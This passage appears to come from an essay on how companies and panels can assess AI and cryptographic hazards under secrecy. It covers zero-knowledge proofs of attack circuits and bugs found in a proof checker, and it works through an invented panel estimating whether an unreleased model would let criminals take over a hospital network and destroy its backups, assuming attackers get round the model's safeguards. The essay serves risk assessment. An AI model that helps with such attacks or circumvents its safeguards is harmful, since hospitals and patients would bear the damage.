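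Instead, they published a program that takes a circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and tests it on about 9,000 random inputs. The proof shows that they have a circuit that passes. They also published the circuit's hash, and generated the test inputs from the circuit so that they couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in $10^{39}$ of passing.

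Readers can check the next part of the argument with a formula from *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). Each point addition takes about 2.7 million gates, plus about 200,000 for looking up stored values. The attack needs 28 additions, so the total is about 81 million gates, which is within the published limit. But the proof doesn't cover the more striking claim that an early quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes. That claim depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

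The checking program also had bugs. About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that seemed to need no Toffoli gates, and the proof passed Google's check. The circuit contained invalid operation codes that the gate counter skipped. It also used the same qubit as both input and output, which let it erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Trail of Bits could find these bugs only because Google had published the program. Google fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to tools such as compilers and proof systems.

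Before the bugs became public, Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, called this kind of proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. That is plausible, since a human reviewer might well miss a mistake in a circuit with millions of operations, but somebody still has to review the checking program.

A company that wanted to prove it had a secret attack on elliptic curves would need a different type of proof from Google's compact format, because the security of that format depends on an elliptic curve. A strong enough attack might let the company forge the proof that the attack existed.

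Several other claims about dangerous capabilities are precise enough to prove:

- **A program has a security flaw.** Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, proved the existence of flaws that were already public, including the Heartbleed bug, without revealing how to exploit them.
- **Someone can steal funds from a blockchain.** *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that make the start and end states public but keep the transactions between them private.
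- **A secret piece of software meets a public specification.** Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, built a prototype that proves this, though the specification may leave out the behaviour that matters.

For some claims, a demonstration would be simpler. To test whether a company can break P-256, an outsider could generate a new key pair and give the company only the public key. If the company returned a message signed with the private key, it would have proved its ability without revealing its method. Attackers would still learn which curve to study, and the company could give the demonstration only if it had enough computing power to run the attack. If the companies only thought they could break encryption with enough computing power, as Axios reported, they couldn't have given such a demonstration.

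The claims that most concern a hazard panel are much harder to state in this way. No program can calculate whether a model would help a novice make a virus, or whether the chance of an attack is 10%. A company could in principle prove that its model failed a fixed set of tests, but not that it would have failed with better prompts. A panel could also use cryptography to prove that its sealed estimates average 16%, but not that 16% is a good estimate.

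### Attacks that run and attacks on paper

Even when outsiders can see all the evidence, some findings are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. One is on HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. It cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic could verify this attack fairly easily because the attack runs from start to finish, and Anthropic published code that demonstrates it.

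The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice. Nobody could run it, so the speed-up can only be calculated. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

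By contrast, Anthropic was much more confident in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, because it could pick a random key and check that the attack recovered it within hours. Computer-checked mathematical proofs fall between these cases, because nobody has to recheck the steps but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

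An outsider can verify a working attack without learning its method, by supplying test keys for it to break. To verify an attack that exists only on paper, the outsider has to read all of it. Secrecy therefore hinders checking least when an attack already works and most when the danger is a matter of argument, such as how cheap an attack will become over the next two years. Companies and governments need panels for this second kind of question.

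### A second team

A second team that hasn't seen the first result can catch mistakes that a hash or a zero-knowledge proof can't. Something close to this happened with Google's secret circuits. About two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher published full designs for circuits with similar resource requirements. The smaller one needs 1,192 qubits for the addition step, compared with Google's 1,175, but uses slightly fewer Toffoli gates.

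Schrottenloher knew Google's figures, so his replication was not blind. According to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he had also worked out the key ideas from Google's earlier papers. Anyone can test a circuit, however its designer arrived at it, so this prior knowledge matters little here. It would matter much more for a probability, because a second panel that knew the first had said 5% would tend to answer near 5%, and nobody can test an estimate by running it.

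The second team should commit to its estimate before seeing the first team's. If it receives the same file as the first team, it can catch errors of reasoning, but it has to run its own test to catch a faulty one. That test has to be independent of the first, because a bug in shared software could make both raise a false alarm. A second alarm from the same software may therefore add almost no evidence.

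Publishing both teams' estimates also shows readers how much the answer depends on who gave it. But a second team means more people learn the secret, and the few people with the right clearance and knowledge may all have attended the same briefings.

Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, did not expect the proofs to keep them secret for even a year. He argues that such proofs are a poor way to protect a method because they draw attention to the problem, other researchers learn from them that a solution exists, and criminals or spies learn whom to threaten. He now thinks researchers should publish openly. His argument is persuasive for an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built, but less so for one that already works. The first two drawbacks also apply to any public warning about a secret attack, including the one in December 2026.

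### A fixed date for release and scoring

None of these methods is as good as eventually releasing the evidence. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs can't replace disclosure, because defenders rely on technical details and other researchers build on published work. Outsiders couldn't properly test the Skipjack panel's verdict until the NSA released the cipher five years later. A panel should set a release date before it starts. Otherwise, the people who made a mistake may get to decide whether to reveal it.

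Exceptions can make a fixed date hard to enforce. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger, Garrity found ten flaws that were past the company's 90-day limit but still undisclosed (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The policy promised details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but elsewhere it said Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch. It also allowed 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. The ten delays may have been within the rules, but outsiders couldn't tell. Anthropic has since published many more findings, including flaws in OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. If it gave a reason and a new date for each late entry, outsiders could tell a permitted delay from a breach of the policy.

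A weakness in widely used mathematics may have to stay secret into the 2030s, until everyone has switched to something else. A panel could release its material in stages, as the ledger does. It might publish a hash immediately, the spread of estimates a year later and the full rationales once the switch is complete. An independent party should keep a copy of the file and the random string, because nobody can verify the commitment without the string.

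Scoring also needs rules set in advance, including when each question closes and who decides the outcome. One result is a poor test of an estimate for a rare event, so the panel could also answer some questions that resolve sooner, such as whether an outside team will reproduce the attack within three months. If even those outcomes are secret, a cleared reviewer could score the estimates and publish only the Brier score and the number of questions. The public would have to trust the reviewer's arithmetic and could not tell how hard the questions were, but they would see if the panel was often wrong.

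## How would a panel be run under secrecy, step by step?

The case in this section is invented. An AI company wants to know whether a model it has trained but not released would let moderately skilled criminals break into a small hospital's network, take control of it and destroy the backups, so that they can demand a ransom. The company asks nine experts. Three are its own staff, three are government officials with security clearances, and three are outside specialists who may see only public evidence. The facilitator comes from another organisation. She is a cleared reviewer, so she can read everything the experts have read.

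### Splitting the hazard into factors

Much of what the company needs to know is not secret. A common way to estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack is to multiply four factors:

$$\text{harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used these four in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of AI-aided cyberattack. They assumed that attackers could get round a model's safeguards, and suggested adding a fifth factor for this once safeguards improve. The invented panel includes it:

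| Factor | Main evidence | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups that would try | Public threat reports | Outside specialists |
| Attempts per group per year | Public threat reports | Outside specialists |
| Chance of getting round the safeguards | The company's secret tests | Staff and officials |
| Chance of success with the model's full ability | The company's and the government's secret tests | All nine |
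| Damage per successful attack | Insurance claims, hospital accounts | Outside specialists |

Only two of the five factors need secret evidence. The outside specialists can publish their figures for the other three for anyone to criticise. Suppose they expect 200 attempts a year and $3 million of damage per success. If attackers can get round the safeguards, every ten percentage points the model adds to the success rate would cost hospitals $60 million a year.

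The public factors may still be the least certain. In the 2025 study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks.

How finely to split each factor is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues found that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But each expert may imagine a different route through the attack, and the estimate leaves out any route that nobody listed. The invented panel splits success into just three stages: getting in, taking control and destroying the backups.

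### What the 2025 models involved

The approach began with a pilot on a single factor, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The pilot used five hacking puzzles from a public benchmark, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success using that model.

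Forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to between 30% and 35% for the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers then excluded two who had misread it.

The full study took much more work. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small firm. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, puts the cost at $10,000 and the duration at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the organisers used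 an AI model to play five different experts.

They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the harm seemed to fall. The apparent fall was partly an artefact, because the AI estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average. The organisers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

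The invented panel takes less work because it judges the company's one actual model instead of five hypothetical ones. Each expert answers four questions about success, one for each stage and one for the attack as a whole.

### Do errors accumulate when estimates are multiplied?

The fourth question is included because small errors at each step produce a large error when the probabilities are multiplied, as with the three tasks in the laboratory trial. An expert who says 80% for each of ten steps, when the true figure is 90%, gets 11% for the whole attack instead of 35%.

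Jenner, commenting on a survey about catastrophic risk from AI, pointed out that many respondents don't really assume that the earlier steps have happened, even when the question tells them to. People tend to make this error in the same direction at every step, so the errors don't cancel, and multiplying the estimates gives a probability that is too low. A model in which any one of several routes leads to disaster would instead give a probability that is too high.

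In the 2025 study's ransomware scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within about 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI estimators'.

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be more accurate to show experts the model and ask them directly for the yearly damage. Multiplying fixed estimates ignores that attackers will try more often if an attack pays well, and that defenders will spend more if they keep losing money. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who has failed a hundred times has learned something for the next attempt.

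SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the answers. The commenter objected that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the parts, and asking only about the parts hides this. The objection seems right, and it matters more under secrecy, when few people can examine the organisers' model.

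Asking for the probability of the whole attack and of each stage lets the facilitator compare the answers. One staff member gives the whole attack 30%, but her estimates for the three stages are 60%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to 18%. When the facilitator points this out, she realises she had pictured an average team at the last stage. A team that has already taken control of the network is probably a strong one, so she raises the last figure to 80%, and the product becomes 29%.

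The facilitator should also multiply each expert's stage probabilities together before averaging across experts, as the 2025 study did. If one expert gives two stages 90% each and another gives them 10% each, their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each stage first would give 50% for each stage and a product of only 25%.

### Wording the question

Experts in the pilot asked how good the victim's defences were and how long the attackers had. They were also unsure whether "can solve" meant succeeding once or every time, and how many attempts were allowed. The later study defined it as succeeding more than nine times in ten.

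The conditions of a test matter as much as the definition of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the number of trials, the computing budget and the software around the model before testing it for cyberattack abilities. A model that completes a practice attack in two trials out of ten could have a true success rate between 3% and 56%. Models also do better as their computing budget grows, so a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.

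After some argument, the panel settles on this target question:

*Ten teams of three people, each with two to five years of experience in computer security, receive the model without its safeguards, $20,000 of computing and ten working days. Will at least five teams take control of a replica of a small hospital's network and destroy its backups?*

An outside laboratory will run this trial, so somebody will eventually be able to score the panel. But the results will arrive months after the company has to decide about the release.

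### A prior from public evidence

Before the staff and officials consult the secret file, everyone reads a public one about earlier models and similar trials. The facilitator then asks the outside specialists for the prior, because staff who have tested the model for months can't easily say what they would have thought without those tests. The specialists answer 3%, 5% and 7%, and the staff and officials agree to start from the median, 5%.

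Some people will not use a starting figure even when it is in the file. One expert in the 2025 study gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for the same factor, apparently without noticing. The facilitator therefore asks the staff and officials for both their final estimate and how far their evidence moved it from 5%.

The facilitator can also test how closely people read by putting errors in the public file, which she should correct before anyone gives an estimate. Murray and colleagues once changed three of the twelve probabilities in a file, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches only half of such errors would catch all three one time in eight.

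### First estimates and the evidence table

The experts then answer ten seed questions, mostly about unpublished tests of the company's earlier models. Ten are too few to rank the experts, so the facilitator uses the scores only to look for severe overconfidence, and finds none. She gives everyone in a group equal weight.

Next, the staff and officials read their secret evidence and answer the target question in private. The staff say 20%, 30% and 70%, and the officials say 10%, 20% and 40%. Each lists the documents they have read by number, and the facilitator checks the lists against the access records:

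| Document | Staff | Officials | Outside specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public file | All three | All three | All three |
| 2. Full logs of the company's practice attacks | All three | None | None |
| 3. The company's summary of those logs | All three | All three | None |
| 4. Results of a classified government test of the model | None | One | None |

The table shows that two of the officials have no information about the model that the staff lack. The third, who gave 40%, is the only person who has read document 4. The facilitator can give the decision-makers this table without revealing what any document contains, if the government lets her mention that document 4 exists.

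Documents 2 and 4 could still contain the same mistake if the government's testers used the company's software, so the facilitator adds a note on who ran each test and with what tools.

### Feedback and second estimates

All nine experts may discuss the wording and the public evidence together. The discussion reveals that the staff member who said 70% had assumed the teams could train the model further. Once the facilitator explains that they can't, she lowers her answer to 30%. In the pilot, one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle similarly fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

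Only the staff and officials see each other's estimates, with the document numbers attached. If the outside specialists learned that people who had read the logs had raised their estimates from 5% to 30%, they would know that the tests had gone badly for the company. They would also be right to raise their own estimates, but the facilitator would then count the staff's evidence twice, so she keeps the outsiders' original answers.

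The officials and the staff should talk in one room if the rules allow it. The pilot split its experts into two groups with identical materials, and the groups' estimates diverged. For the fourth puzzle, the three experts left in one group gave final estimates between 55% and 60%, while the two in the other both said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which are messier. If the invented panel's staff and officials met separately, a gap between their answers might reflect who had talked to whom, and the facilitator could mistake it for a difference in evidence.

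The staff's second estimates are 20%, 30% and 30%, the officials' are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the outside specialists' are still 3%, 5% and 7%. The group medians are 30%, 20% and 5%.

### Combining the answers and applying the threshold

The company set its rule before the panel met. At 10% it will release the model only to vetted customers. At 25% it will postpone the release, and at 50% it will also stop its own staff from using the model for anything except safety tests. The facilitator's choice of method would decide which of these happens:

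| Method | Combined answer | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three medians | 18% | Release to vetted customers only |
| Officials saw only part of what staff saw | 30% | Postpone the release |
| Officials and staff had independent evidence | 67% | Postpone the release and restrict internal use |

The plain average is the hardest to defend. The outside specialists' 5% is the prior, and averaging it in treats their lack of secret evidence as evidence of safety. If the company had invited six outsiders instead of three and they had given similar answers, the average would have dropped from 18% to 15% without anyone learning anything new.

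If the officials saw only a summary of the logs, and the staff read those logs in full, the officials' 20% adds nothing to the staff's 30%. If the two groups had independent evidence, the odds formula gives a factor of about 8.1 for the staff's evidence and 4.75 for the officials', and together these raise the probability from 5% to 67%. If evidence that both groups saw accounted for a factor of two, the result would be about 50%.

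The independent answer also depends on the prior. It would be 78% with a prior of 3%, the outsiders' lowest figure, and 59% with a prior of 7%, their highest. Both are above 50%, so this uncertainty would not affect the company's decision. If the company's only threshold had been 10%, it could have ignored the overlap too, since all three methods give more than that. The facilitator should check which disagreements could change the decision before spending the experts' time on them.

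Few real thresholds are this exact. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies as they stood in July 2026. Google DeepMind's referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and OpenAI's lower threshold referred to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic's policy from February had no cyber threshold. If a panel had reported 30% to any of them, the company could have decided afterwards whether 30% was too much. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which regulators set the limit in advance, developers estimate the risk and independent experts audit the estimate.

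Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. An estimate of 26% for the hospital attack isn't meaningfully different from one of 24%. A company still has to set a threshold, but it could promise in advance to get a second opinion when the estimate is within a few points of it.

### Reporting dissent

The panel can't use the 67%, because the evidence table shows that two of the three officials had no independent evidence. But the staff's 30% leaves out document 4. The only person who had read that document said 40%, while a colleague who had read just the summary said 20%. The odds at 40% are about 2.7 times the odds at 20%, and the reader confirms that the document moved her by roughly that much. Multiplying the odds at the staff's 30% by the same factor gives 53%, which is above the company's highest threshold.

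The official may have misread document 4, or she may simply be more easily alarmed than her colleague. The facilitator's report to the company's board therefore gives both figures:

- The combined answer is 30% if document 4 adds nothing, and 53% if it is as strong as its only reader thinks.
- Individual answers after discussion ranged from 3% to 40%, and only the six experts with secret evidence went above 7%.
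- One first estimate of 70% rested on a misunderstanding about further training, which the expert has since corrected.
- Before acting on either figure, the board should ask for a second cleared person to read document 4.

The last item is more useful than refining the arithmetic further. If the second reader agrees that the government's test was alarming and sound, the company has a reason to restrict internal use. If not, the company can postpone the release without restricting internal use.

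The rule should also specify which figure counts while that question is open. This company's rule is to use the higher one until the second reader reports. That will sometimes restrict a harmless model for a few weeks, but without such a rule, executives who want to keep using the model could pick the lower figure, 30%.

Outsiders get a shorter report that leaves out document 4 and the answer from the only member who read it. The shorter report gives the target question, the threshold, the action taken and the public factors in full, and states that at least one member dissented in favour of a higher estimate. The facilitator also publishes a hash of the complete report and sets a date for its release.

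### When there are only days

The full procedure would take several weeks, but the board might need an answer in three days if a rival were about to release a similar model. The pilot, which allowed 15 minutes per puzzle including discussion, shows that experts can give usable numbers quickly. But its organisers listed the short time among its weaknesses, and two of seven experts had misunderstood the question. When time is short, it is worth having each expert restate the question in their own words before answering it.

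The facilitator can drop the new seed questions and use old scores if she has them. She can also skip the three stages and ask only about the whole attack, because experts short of time are likely to make mistakes with conditional probabilities. Published figures are enough for the number of attackers and the damage. She can postpone long written rationales, as long as everyone lists their documents.

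She should keep the prior, the private first estimates and the evidence table, which together need less than a day:

1. **Day one.** The panel agrees on the wording, and the outside specialists give a prior from public evidence.
2. **Day two.** The staff and officials read the secret evidence, answer privately and list the documents they used. The facilitator fills in the table.
3. **Day three.** The experts talk for an hour and answer again. The facilitator combines the answers and reports any dissent.

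This works only if the preparation is already done. Nobody can get a security clearance in three days, and a board that chooses its threshold after hearing that the panel's estimate is 30% is likely to choose one that allows the decision it already prefers. A company that expects to need such panels should have a facilitator, cleared experts and a written threshold ready before it finishes training the model.
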